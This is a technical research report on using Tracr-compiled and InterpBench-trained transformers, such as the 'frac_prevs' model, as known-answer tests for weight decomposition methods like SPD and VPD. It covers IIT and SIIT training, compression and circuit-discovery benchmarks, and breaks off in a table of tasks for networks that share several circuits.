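Lindner and colleagues describe in their appendices how Tracr constructs each block. This report derives the weights of the `frac_prevs` model, and the decomposition that a method like SPD should find, from that construction. Neither is the result of a reported experiment.

The first MLP needs only one neuron. Its input matrix reads the dimension for the token x, its output matrix writes to `is_x`, and every other entry of both matrices is zero. In the working head, the product of the value and output matrices maps `is_x` to `frac_prevs`, so it has a single nonzero entry and rank one.

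Most of the structure lies in the query and key matrices. Tracr first builds their product. It puts a 1 wherever the program selects a key for a query and a 0 elsewhere, adds ½ for the BOS token, and multiplies everything by 100. For the input x, a, c, x, the attention scores before the softmax are:

| Position taking information | BOS | x | a | c | x | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (x) | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
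| 2 (a) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 (c) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 4 (x) | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1/2 |

A gap of 50 in the scores makes a selected token's attention weight about 5 × 10²¹ times an unselected token's, so the selected tokens share practically all the attention equally.

For a model that accepts n tokens after the BOS token, the scores of 100 form a triangular n-by-n matrix, which has rank n. The BOS scores add one to the rank because they come from different dimensions (`one` on the query side, the BOS token on the key side). The product of the query and key matrices therefore has rank n + 1, so each matrix needs at least n + 1 rank-one subcomponents.

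| Matrices | Content | Expected subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | adds nothing to the stream | none with importance above 0 |
| First MLP, input and output | token x → neuron → `is_x` | 1 in each matrix |
| Second attention layer, query and key | the triangle and the BOS scores | n + 1 in each matrix |
| Second attention layer, value and output | `is_x` → `frac_prevs` | 1 in each matrix |
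| Second MLP | adds nothing to the stream | none with importance above 0 |

Many sets of n + 1 pieces add up to the same query matrix, but one set suits the data best because exactly one position dimension is active at a time. If each piece reads a single position, each token needs only one piece. Singular value decomposition would give pieces that mix positions, so every token would need several.

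With this split, one can list what each token should need. At the c in the third place, the model needs the query piece and the key piece for position 3, plus the piece of the output matrix that writes the result. An x in the fourth place needs the corresponding three, and also the two MLP pieces and the value piece, making six. (Before the first x the output is 0, and the model can do without some of these.)

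The two BOS pieces are part of the weights, so a faithful decomposition has to include them. At ordinary positions, though, removing them only changes a score of 50 to 0 next to scores of 100, which has no visible effect. They matter only for the output at the BOS token itself, which nobody reads. Their importance should therefore be 0 on every relevant input, even though they are a deliberate part of Tracr's construction. The BOS pieces are essential, however, in a compiled model that sorts a list, because it has to count how many tokens each selector picks out. The model attends to the BOS token along with the w selected tokens, so BOS receives a weight of 1/(1 + w), and the next MLP recovers w from that fraction.

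### Importances below 1

The query pieces are needed, but their correct causal importance is less than 1. At the second position of the input "x, a", scaling down the query piece lowers both scores of 100 equally, so the two tokens still share the attention equally. At 60 per cent of its strength, the scores are 60, against 50 for BOS, and the output is still 0.5 to four decimal places. At 40 per cent, BOS gets nearly all the attention and the output falls to almost zero. Under a search for the worst masks, as in VPD, the correct importance is therefore slightly more than one half. Under SPD's random masks it could be a bit lower, because those usually weaken the BOS scores too.

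The key pieces behave differently because each one affects the score of only one token. If the mask leaves the x at full strength and reduces the a by 1 per cent, the scores become 100 and 99. The x then gets 73 per cent of the attention instead of half, and the output rises from 0.5 to 0.73. The key pieces therefore need an importance very close to 1. An experimenter who didn't know about this difference might see an importance of 0.55 for the query pieces and wrongly conclude that the method had failed.

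The same head is an extreme case of the problem settled attention causes for APD's gradient scores. Removing the query piece changes the output by 0.5, but the gradient-based estimate of that change is about 5 × 10⁻²¹. APD could keep these weights only by bundling them into a component that scores well for some other reason, such as containing the value matrix. L3D also uses gradients, so it would get almost no signal for this piece.

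These extreme scores may make a compiled transformer harder to decompose than one would expect from its size. But an experimenter could lower the factor from its default of 100 to 10, which would make the attention softer and introduce output errors of up to about 1 per cent.

### What exact weights leave open

A head depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so replacing W_Q with M·W_Q and W_K with (M⁻¹)ᵀ·W_K, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the head's behavior unchanged. A query subcomponent UVᵀ then becomes (MU)Vᵀ, which reads the same direction but writes a different one. Researchers comparing a decomposition with the compiled program can therefore rely on the directions the query subcomponents read and on the product of the two matrices, but not on the directions the query subcomponents write, because those depend on an arbitrary choice by the compiler.

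Lookup tables raise a harder question. Suppose that a program turns the digits 0 to 3 into "even" or "odd". Tracr's MLP for this has one neuron per answer. Its input matrix connects 0 and 2 to the "even" neuron and 1 and 3 to the "odd" neuron. There are at least three defensible ways to count its mechanisms:

| View | Pieces of the input matrix | Pieces needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism: the whole table | one part of rank 2 | 1 |
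| One mechanism per answer | 2 (one reads 0 and 2, the other 1 and 3) | 1 |
| One mechanism per entry | 4 (each reads one digit) | 1 |

The program has one operation here, which supports the first view. SPD uses rank-one pieces, so it can't return the whole table as one subcomponent, and its minimality loss is the same for two pieces as for four. VPD's extra loss favours four rarely used pieces over two frequently used ones. Knowing every weight exactly does not show which method is right, because the weights are the same in all three cases and the methods define a mechanism differently.

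The data narrow the choice of decomposition more when a function has two inputs. To combine two digits from 0 to 9, Tracr uses one neuron for each of the 100 pairs. The neuron for the pair (i, j) computes ReLU(xᵢ + yⱼ − 1), which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The input matrix reads 21 dimensions (ten for each digit and the constant) and has rank 19. Splitting it by input dimension gives 21 pieces, and each pair of digits needs three of them. Splitting it by neuron gives 100 pieces, and each pair needs only one, since the ReLU keeps the other neurons at zero however the masks scale them. The correct answer under the minimality loss is therefore 100 subcomponents in a matrix of rank 19. Tracr models have no superposition in the residual stream, but a model of this kind would still test whether a method can find many more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix.

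A correct decomposition may also group its pieces differently from the program. In the `frac_prevs` model, the two MLP pieces and the value piece are all needed at exactly the tokens that are x's. VPD's clustering would therefore tend to group these three, although the program assigns the MLP to `is_x` and the value matrix to the next operation. It would also tend to pair each position's query and key pieces. The program has two operations, but the result would be one component for "this token is an x", one for each position, and one for writing the output. It would be unfair to mark this wrong, because it would be a reasonable description of the network.

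The kind of ablation also matters here. The attention pattern in `frac_prevs` depends only on position, not on the tokens, so an interchange intervention that swaps in the queries and keys from another input of the same length changes nothing. By that test, the queries and keys are outside the circuit. But scaling the query and key weights to zero destroys the output, and this is the relevant test for scoring a weight decomposition.

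### Compressing a compiled model

In a real network, features share dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more like this by compressing the residual stream. They froze the original weights and trained a single matrix that maps the original D dimensions to a smaller number d. The compressed model applies this matrix whenever a layer writes to the stream, and its transpose whenever a layer reads from it. Training minimises the error in the final output plus the squared difference between the layer outputs of the original and compressed models, so the compressed model should get the right answers in the same way as the original.

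In the Tracr paper, compressing the `frac_prevs` model from 14 dimensions to 6 caused almost no loss in performance. In a version compressed to 8 dimensions, the token x and the variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` mostly kept their own dimensions, though x and `is_x` partly overlapped, presumably because they carry nearly the same information. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c disappeared, since the task doesn't need them. The position dimensions, only one of which is on at a time, ended up in overlapping directions, as expected from superposition. Principal component analysis, a standard way of reducing dimensions, did not separate the useful features from the useless ones.

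If the layers keep working as before, the decomposition of the original model carries over to the compressed one. With compression matrix C, a subcomponent UVᵀ that reads from the stream becomes U(CV)ᵀ, and one that writes to the stream becomes (CU)Vᵀ. These still have rank one and still add up to the new weights. This too is a derivation. Compression would provide a transformer with superposition and a candidate for its correct decomposition, a combination that tests of weight decomposition lack.

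Compression doesn't always preserve what the layers compute. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a compiled model that sorts a list of distinct numbers. The compressed model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The difference came from the variable that stores each token's target position. The compiled model uses a separate dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed model seems to store the position as a number along a single dimension. The carried-over pieces would still add up to the weights, but pieces meant for different positions would now read almost the same direction, so they might no longer be the simplest account of what the model does. Lindner and colleagues accept that the compiler's labels are then no longer an exact ground truth.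 They checked only a few models, and the failure happened under a fairly strict training setup, so each compressed model needs its own comparison of layer outputs before it is used as a test.

Compression also leaves much of the artificiality in place. The layers are still hand-built, and their attention is close to all-or-nothing. A RASP program gives one definite output, whereas a language model produces probabilities for the next token, and its circuits often only raise or lower some of those probabilities. Lindner and colleagues mention a cruder option, which is to rotate the residual stream so that variables no longer line up with single dimensions. This wouldn't create superposition, but a method that only works when features line up with the axes would no longer find the variables.

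*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) argues that when a transformer has very few nonzero weights, the raw weights are already a candidate for the basic units and need no decomposition. The argument is about sparse weights learned in training, but it applies more strongly to Tracr. In the `frac_prevs` model, listing the nonzero entries of the MLP, value and output matrices gives the correct pieces. A decomposition method that finds these pieces therefore does no better than reading the matrices, unless someone rotates or compresses the model first.

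### Benchmarks and decompilers

RASP programs are slow to write, which for some time limited the supply of compiled models. In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 programs and their compiled transformers. They first asked a version of GPT-4 to write each program, which it did correctly for 49, and they wrote the rest by hand. Each program had to compile, give the right output on 1,000 test inputs, pass Tracr's validity check, and produce a transformer with matching outputs. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43, and the largest transformer has 2.7 million weights. The models are available in PyTorch, so they should need little preparation before a decomposition method can be run on them.

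Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because compiled weights are much sparser and simpler than trained ones. They reason that a method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, so failure on a compiled model counts against a method but success proves little. Lindner and colleagues agree about success, calling such evaluations "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique", but add that some methods might rely on features that only real models have. This caveat seems right for weight decomposition. A method could fail on `frac_prevs` just because a 1 per cent change to a key piece disrupts the attention, which would be little evidence of how it performs on trained networks with softer attention. The failure would be much stronger evidence against the method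 if it persisted after the experimenter lowered the factor of 100.

Other interpretability methods have already been tested on compiled models, and their results suggest that the basic test is easy to pass. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports a test of whether a method could identify the query, key and value vectors that belong to the circuit in four programs: reversing a list, `frac_prevs`, sorting, and sorting by frequency. The method's area under the ROC curve was 1.0 on all four, which means perfect separation, while guessing gives 0.5. The paper also notes a limitation of compiled transformers, which is that each does only one task, so there are no inputs on which its circuit is off. A weight decomposition therefore lacks the most basic contrast, between inputs that use a mechanism and inputs that don't, leaving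 only variation within the task, such as whether the current token is an x.

Compiled circuits behave as circuits should. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduces statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. Of six circuits from the literature, the hard-coded ones matched the ideal, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The discovered circuits may be incomplete or wrong, or trained networks may not divide so cleanly into circuits. In the second case, a decomposition method tuned on Tracr models would assume cleaner divisions than trained networks have.

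It is also possible to train a network to read programs directly from compiled weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them all. They then trained a transformer that takes the weight matrices as input and writes out the program, much as a speech recogniser turns sound into text. On 1,000 new programs, they measured its performance in two ways:

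| Measure | Decompiler gets the true program up to each point | Decompiler continues from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles without error | 60% | 91% |
| Computes the same function | 41% | 73% |

The paper's summary combines the best figure from each column, more than 30% exact and more than 70% functionally equivalent, but no single way of running the decompiler achieved both. The right-hand column is closer to real use, where the true program is unknown.

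Even so, recovering a working program from weights alone about three times in four is a good result, and it confirms that compiled weights hold the program in a readable form. It is weaker evidence about interpretability in general, because the decompiler trained on half a million outputs of the same compiler and could learn patterns specific to that compiler, which trained networks don't share. The decompiler is also roughly a thousand times larger than the networks it decompiles.

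The decompiler's mistakes are perhaps more interesting for weight decomposition than its successes. In one, the original program took the absolute value of a count, and the decompiler instead replaced negative values with zero. The two programs do the same thing because a count is never negative. Thurnherr and Riesen note that different programs may even compile to identical weights. When that happens, nobody should expect a decomposition to recover the program the author wrote, because no method could identify it from the weights alone.

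*ALTA* presents a similar language and compiler that can also express loops, and InterpBench trains more natural networks to implement circuits specified by Tracr programs. *Circuits in Superposition* suggests extending Tracr so that many compiled circuits share one network, whose weights would be the sum of one part per circuit. This would provide the missing contrast between inputs that use a circuit and inputs that don't.

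No one appears to have published a run of APD, SPD, VPD or L3D on a Tracr model. The closest work is *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025), which adapted SPD to transformers and tried it on a small trained one. The `frac_prevs` model would be an easy place to start, since it is tiny and one can work out in advance that a correct decomposition should contain 2n + 6 subcomponents.

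## Transformers trained to contain a given circuit (InterpBench)

Unlike Tracr, InterpBench specifies only what certain heads and MLPs must compute, and learns the weights by gradient descent. One of its models implements `frac_prevs`, so this task has both a compiled and a trained version.

The trained version has two layers with four heads each. As Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, its circuit consists of the first layer's MLP, which marks each x, and one head in the second layer, which averages the marks. The other seven heads and the second MLP are supposed to do nothing.

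### Interchange Intervention Training

The training method builds on Interchange Intervention Training (IIT), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They start from the idea that a network has a particular causal structure if it responds as that structure would to interventions on its internal values, and that correct answers on ordinary inputs are not enough.

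IIT therefore requires a *high-level causal model*, such as a program, whose variables and their effects are known. It also requires a mapping Π that assigns each variable V to some part of the network. For most of InterpBench, the causal model is a transformer compiled by Tracr, whose heads and MLPs are the variables.

Training makes the same interchange intervention on both models. It takes a base input b and a source input s, runs both models on b, and replaces V in the causal model and Π(V) in the network with the values they have on s. The loss measures how far apart the two outputs are:

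L_IIT = Σ_b,s Loss( H(b, V ← s), N(b, Π(V) ← s) )

Here H is the causal model, N is the network, and "V ← s" means that V takes its value from the source input. Loss is the squared error for tasks with a numerical answer and cross-entropy for classification.

In `frac_prevs`, one variable is `is_x`, and the first MLP has to carry it. An intervention on it might look like this:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
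|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | x | a | c | x |
| Output without intervention | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Source input | a | x | x | a |
| `is_x` on the source input | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct output on the base input, with `is_x` from the source | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The network has to produce the last row when its first MLP's output comes from the source input and everything earlier comes from the base input. If the network detected x's somewhere else, the intervention would have the wrong effect and the loss would be high.

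*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses IIT outside interpretability benchmarks, on models for people with type 1 diabetes. The paper notes that different mappings can give different results, and that a loss of zero guarantees that the causal model is a valid abstraction of the network, meaning a correct higher-level description of it.

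### What IIT leaves untested

The guarantee is limited because IIT intervenes only on parts that the mapping includes. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the problem with a causal model that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which belongs to the circuit.

A hypothetical network of this kind could have nodes A, B and C, where A = x, B = 2A and C = 2, and output their sum. Only A is mapped to the causal model's variable. On the base input 1, the nodes are 1, 2 and 2, and the output is 5, as it should be. With 4 as the source input, the interventions give:

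| Node replaced | Values of A, B, C | Output | Output if the mapping were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 8, 2 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 1, 8, 2 | 11 | 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 2 | 5 | 5 |

IIT tests only the first row, and that row is correct because B is computed from A and changes with it. The IIT loss is therefore zero for every pair of inputs, even though B supplies two thirds of the slope and the mapping assigns it no role.

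Strict Interchange Intervention Training (SIIT), the version that Gupta and colleagues developed for InterpBench, adds a *strictness loss*. It picks a part U that the mapping leaves out, replaces its activation with the one from the source input, and penalises any departure from the correct answer y_b:

L_strict = Σ_b,s Loss( y_b, N(b, U ← s) )

With squared error, replacing B in the example adds (11 − 5)² = 36 to this loss. Training would push the network towards a solution such as A = 3x, B = 0 and C = 2, where only A depends on the input.

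C still contributes 2 in this solution. The strictness loss allows this because C has the same value on every input, so an interchange replaces 2 with 2. SIIT therefore makes the unmapped parts have a constant effect across the task's inputs without making them inactive, and they may behave differently on inputs from outside the task.

A third loss, the *behaviour loss*, compares the network's output with the correct answer when nobody intervenes. Without it, the network might learn to behave correctly only during interventions. The original algorithm updates the weights separately for each of the three losses.

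Replacing one unmapped part at a time also misses parts that duplicate each other. Suppose that three unmapped parts each hold a copy of a yes-or-no answer, and the output follows the majority. Replacing any one of them never changes the output, so the strictness loss is zero even though the three together determine the answer. Gupta and colleagues call this backup behaviour. For the models they added later, they selected each unmapped part with a probability of one half and replaced all the selected parts at once. In the example, this would replace at least two of the three copies half the time, which can change the output and so raise the loss. The step from APD to SPD was similar, since SPD introduced training against random combinations of removals.

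### The 86 models

InterpBench contains 85 transformers trained to implement Tracr programs and one trained on a simplified circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared in it only once. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the Tracr-based models and the IOI model in their evaluation, and added the other 69 afterwards.

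The networks are a little larger than the compiled ones they imitate. Tracr usually produces one or two heads per layer, and Gupta and colleagues raised this to as many as four so that some heads could be left out of the circuit. They halved the internal dimension of each head. The residual stream is as wide as a layer's heads combined, and each MLP has four neurons per residual stream dimension. Each compiled MLP maps to the MLP in the same layer of the trained network, and each compiled head maps to a randomly chosen head in that layer.

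Training took one to eight hours per model on a single graphics card, with 20,000 to 120,000 inputs per task. Gupta and colleagues measured success with two percentages. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is how often the network and the causal model agree after the same intervention on a mapped part. *Strict interchange intervention accuracy* (SIIA) is how often the output stays the same after an intervention on an unmapped part. They trained the 16 main models until both percentages reached 100% on validation data.

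The later models came close to this but did not always reach it. The lowest SIIA in Gupta and colleagues' list is 99.6%, for a model that counts how often each token occurs. A settings file in the model repository, uploaded under the title *Add new models*, shows that training for one of the later tasks could stop at 99.9%.

The method works better on some tasks than others. In a test on seven tasks, with ten random seeds each and only 20 passes through the data, the average standard deviation was about 7 percentage points for accuracy and about 8 and 9 for the two intervention accuracies. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes an attempt to extend the collection by applying the same procedure to 30 more programs. Only eight succeeded, because 21 of the trained transformers failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs and one program took too long to compile.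 It is therefore doubtful that researchers could produce such a model for any circuit they like.

Most of the circuits are very small. Khan and colleagues examined 84 of the Tracr-based models and counted 163 parts in their circuits, 120 of them MLPs and 43 attention heads. The average circuit has 1.94 parts, and the largest has ten. Since there are only 43 heads, at least 41 of the 84 circuits contain no attention head. Many of the tasks apply one function to each number separately, such as cubing it or checking whether it is prime. For a task like that, the known answer may only identify which MLP computes the function, which is little help in determining how a method should divide that MLP's weights.

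The IOI model has six layers with four heads each, a stream of 64 dimensions, and 16 dimensions per head. Its causal model is the chain of three heads described earlier. The first, the duplicate-token head, outputs the first position of a repeated token, or −1 if there is none. The other two are the S-inhibition head (S is the sentence's subject, whose name is repeated) and the name-mover head. Gupta and colleagues map each of the three to an entire layer of the network, not to a single head. A decomposition that spreads duplicate detection over all four heads of the right layer is therefore consistent with the known circuit.

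### Checking that the circuits are there

To test whether the strictness loss was needed, Gupta and colleagues trained a second set of networks with its weight set to zero and everything else unchanged. They made interchange interventions on each head and MLP, one at a time, and counted how often the output changed. In the SIIT networks, as in the compiled ones, parts outside the circuit had effects close to zero. In the IIT networks, which were trained without the strictness loss, these parts often had large effects, as B does in the 3x + 2 example, so IIT alone does not give reliable ground truth.

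The contrast with an ordinary language model is even stronger. Earlier researchers found a circuit of 26 heads for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and others have used it as the right answer when testing new methods. Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on this circuit with 10,000 sentences. Replacing a part inside the circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for parts outside, and some outside parts mattered more than some inside ones. Replacing the first layer's MLP changed the output 99.9% of the time, but the original work had not studied it and the circuit doesn't include it. In InterpBench's own IOI model, replacing any circuit part changed at least 48% of the outputs, and replacing any other part changed no more than 0.1%.

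These figures all come from interchange interventions, the operation that the models were trained on. As a check on robustness, Gupta and colleagues repeated the measurements with mean and zero ablation. The results for five of the 16 main models show how much the choice matters:

| Task | Median effect of circuit parts (interchange) | Largest effect outside the circuit: interchange | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
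|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's so far (`frac_prevs`) | 100% | 9% | 9% | 43% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing brackets | 86% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Extract the unique tokens | 14% | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Copy the input unchanged | 50% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Is each token's length odd or even? | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Mean ablation and interchange give the same result for the parts outside the circuit, but in eight of the 16 models, zeroing at least one of these parts changed some of the outputs. A constant contribution like that of node C would produce this pattern, since zeroing C turns the output 5 into 3 while the other two interventions leave it at 5. Gupta and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Most of the outside parts with a large effect under zero ablation had small activations that varied little. Among the exceptions was the last MLP in a model that counts words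 by length, whose role they could not explain. These exceptions leave open the possibility that some of the circuits are slightly wrong.

The table also shows that parts of the circuit can have no effect on the output. In the model that copies its input, some circuit parts changed every output and others changed none. If a decomposition gave a part that changed none an importance of 0, it would describe the network correctly even though the part is labeled as in the circuit.

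Removing all the parts outside the circuit together gives a less reassuring result than removing them one at a time. When Gupta and colleagues replaced every such part with its mean, accuracy stayed above 90% in seven of the 14 classification models, but fell to 63% in the model that copies its input, 53% in the bracket model, and zero in the `frac_prevs` model.

They offer two explanations: replacing many activations at once puts the network in a state that never occurs in normal use, and numerical tasks are sensitive to small shifts because any output off by 0.05 or more counts as wrong. Allowing errors of up to 0.25 raises the accuracy of the `frac_prevs` model to 84%, but its correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. Small effects may add up. Each of the eight outside parts could shift the output by slightly less than 0.05 without registering as an effect,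 and together they could shift it by almost 0.4. Backup behaviour is another possibility, since Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models before they started replacing several parts at once. In either case, the claim that the outside parts do nothing is well supported for each part alone but poorly supported for all of them in combination. SPD and VPD test combinations, so marking outside parts as needed could be justified on some of these models.

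### How natural the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with "natural" ones, which learned the same tasks from correct answers alone. They trained extra networks with exactly the same architecture as the compiled ones so that size would not distort the comparison. The measurements therefore show the effect of SIIT, but they come from these extra networks and not from the benchmark models, which have additional heads.

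One test compared the distributions of individual weights on the `frac_prevs` task using the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are the same. In another test, Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, an automatic method for finding circuits, at many levels of strictness. They replaced everything it excluded from the circuit with mean activations and recorded how accuracy changed across levels. If two networks respond similarly, their accuracies should be correlated.

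| Compared with a natural network | KL divergence of the weights (`frac_prevs`) | Correlation of accuracies (average of five tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |

SIIT networks resemble natural ones much more closely than compiled networks do. IIT networks are slightly closer still, perhaps because IIT constrains less of the network, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support firm claims. On most tasks, the circuits were also harder to identify with ACDC in SIIT networks than in compiled ones, as one would expect if compiled circuits are unusually easy to find.

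The distribution of a model's weights is weak evidence that the model is a realistic test of weight decomposition. Randomly shuffling a matrix's entries preserves their distribution but changes the matrix's rank, the directions it reads and writes, and what it computes, which are the properties a decomposition depends on. It would be more informative to compare the singular values of SIIT and natural matrices, or the number of subcomponents the same method needs for each.

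### What the models revealed about circuit discovery

InterpBench was built to test *circuit discovery* methods, which treat a transformer as a graph and try to find the nodes and edges that matter for a task. The nodes are heads and MLPs (or the query, key and value parts of heads), and the edges are the connections between them. None of these methods splits the weights inside a node, but their results are still useful here because some of these methods rely on the same operations as weight decomposition methods.

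ACDC works backwards from the output. It intervenes on one edge at a time and removes the edge if this changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Gupta and colleagues compared it with four other methods on the 16 main models, scoring each by the area under its ROC curve for identifying the true edges. The effect size in this table is the probability that ACDC scores higher than the other method when one picks a result of each at random, so 0.5 means no difference:

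| Method | How it selects the circuit | p-value against ACDC | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing (SP) | learns a mask over the nodes, with a penalty for keeping them | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Edgewise SP | does the same for edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | estimates the effect of each edge from a gradient | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | averages the gradient over several points | 0.099 | 0.56 |

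An earlier comparison found no clear difference between ACDC and SP on a handful of tasks, most of them with circuits that people had found by hand. The difference is clear on InterpBench. Because its circuits are known, researchers can use it to rank methods that looked equally good when the reference circuits were uncertain.

The smaller differences need more care. The paper names an unpaired test, but with 16 models per method, such a test would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect size of 0.54. The reported values fit better with a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. If the test was paired, ACDC beats edgewise SP fairly consistently but by very little. Gupta and colleagues also conclude that integrated gradients make EAP as good as ACDC. A p-value of 0.099 on 16 models doesn't establish that, although the effect size suggests that any gap is small. ACDC also did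 worse than every method except plain EAP on one task, deciding whether a token's length is odd or even, and nobody has explained why.

Gupta and colleagues looked into EAP's poor results and found that the gradients in SIIT models were very small. They suspect this is because the models were trained to 100% on both intervention accuracies. That makes sense for classification, where EAP uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.999, the gradient with respect to that answer's score is only −0.001, even if removing an important head would change the answer completely. Averaging gradients over points between two inputs helps, because some of those points lie where the output is changing.

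APD's gradient scores could have the same problem, though it may be milder because they use gradients of the outputs rather than of a loss. SPD and VPD seem less likely to have it, because they use masks to partly remove parts of the network during training. This gives them information from many points between a part being intact and being fully removed, somewhat as integrated gradients do. But they still learn by gradient descent, and nobody has measured whether small gradients slow them down on these models.

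SP is even more similar to SPD, since both learn masks under a penalty for keeping too much. SP learns one fixed mask for a whole task, while SPD predicts new importances for every input and token. SP did poorly when it masked nodes and much better when it masked edges, which suggests that the choice of units to mask can matter as much as the way the mask is learned.

### Later uses of the models

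Most benchmarks still do not use known circuits. Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025, with one track for finding circuits and another for locating the variables that a model computes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the circuit track scores methods across circuits of several sizes by their *faithfulness*, which is how well the selected parts reproduce the full model's behaviour. Methods can therefore be tested on ordinary language models, where the true circuit is unknown, but a high score does not prove that a method found the true circuit.

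In the shared task, a competition on MIB, combining several methods worked well, as did filtering out parts whose effects were unstable. InterpBench would be good for checking whether such improvements in faithfulness also bring methods closer to the true edges.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* uses InterpBench models to train and test circuit finders, and labels the correct circuit separately for each head's query, key and value inputs. SIIT doesn't guarantee that level of detail, because Gupta and colleagues trained their models to match whole heads. They note that a trained head may solve its task through its attention pattern, through the information it moves, or through both. In their evaluation, they counted a head as found if a method selected any of its three inputs. Separate query, key and value labels could therefore be wrong for the trained network if they were carried over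 from the compiled program.

Khan and colleagues used the models to test whether language-model agents could work out what each part of a given circuit does, marking the answers against the original programs. The agents could inspect activations, form a hypothesis and test it by intervening. The best agent chose the correct role from five categories for 79% of the parts, and the best agent on whole tasks described 83% of them correctly. Written explanations of single parts were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. Similar agents might one day label the output of a weight decomposition, but these agents were given the correct circuit, which a decomposition method would first have to find.

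### What a weight decomposition would have to match

No published work appears to have run a weight decomposition method on an InterpBench model, though any obstacles are only practical. Christensen and Smith ran their version of SPD on GPT-2 small and found subcomponents related to "golf" and "basketball". InterpBench models are far smaller, load with a standard interpretability library, and come with a list of the edges in each circuit.

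A decomposition of the trained `frac_prevs` model should place the subcomponents that respond to x's in the first MLP, and those that average the marks in one particular head of the second layer. Other parts of the model may supply constants, but they should not carry information about which tokens are x's.

We can't tell from the known circuit how many subcomponents the head should have. For inputs of up to n tokens, the compiled head needs at least n + 1 in its query matrix and as many in its key matrix. A trained head could need far fewer. Suppose it can't attend to later positions, as in most language models. If its query and key matrices were zero, it would attend equally to every position so far, including the BOS token at the start. Adding one rank-one piece to each matrix, so that the BOS token gets a very low score, would be enough to make the head average equally over the real tokens.

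This head and the compiled one give practically the same output for every input and respond the same way to every intervention that SIIT makes, but this head has a single query piece while the compiled one has n + 1. If SPD returned one piece for the trained model, it would be correct, but a comparison with the compiled program would count it as a failure. To find out how many pieces the trained head has, an experimenter would have to examine its matrices, for instance by computing the rank of their product.

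Gupta and colleagues suggest two extensions that would make the models more informative. One is to train with mappings to *subspaces* (chosen sets of directions in the activations) instead of whole heads. This would specify some of the directions that subcomponents should read and write, which is close to what a weight decomposition returns. The other is to put many circuits into each model, so that some inputs leave a given circuit unused, which isn't possible in these models or Tracr's.

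## Several known circuits sharing one network

A network that performs only one task gives a weight decomposition little to separate. If every input needs every piece of the circuit, the description-length rule for clustering always favours merging the pieces. The shortest description is then a single component containing the whole circuit, which is accurate but explains nothing about how the circuit works.

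Braun and colleagues developed weight decomposition for networks that have learned many mechanisms and use only a small fraction of them on any input. Recording the activity of all C components takes C·α bits per input, where α is the number of bits used for each component's activity. Recording only the active components takes log₂C + α bits for each, because each one must also be identified. With 1,024 components and α = 5, the full list takes 5,120 bits, and a list of three active components takes 45. If all 1,024 were active, identifying and recording each one would take 15,360 bits. Splitting a network into many parts therefore gives a shorter description only when most of the parts are inactive. A test network for weight decomposition should contain several circuits and use few of them at a time.

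### Training several circuits into one MLP

Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024) used SIIT, the training method behind InterpBench, to make several circuits pass through the same MLP. They hoped this would produce *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. They could have forced two circuits onto the same neurons, but they specified only each circuit's MLP so that the sharing would arise through gradient descent. The circuits do not share attention heads.

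They designed four tasks:

| Task | What the network reports at each position |
|---|---|
| Parentheses balancer | whether the parentheses so far are balanced |
| Left greater | whether there are more opening than closing parentheses |
| Duplicate remover | the token, or a blank if it repeats the token just before it |
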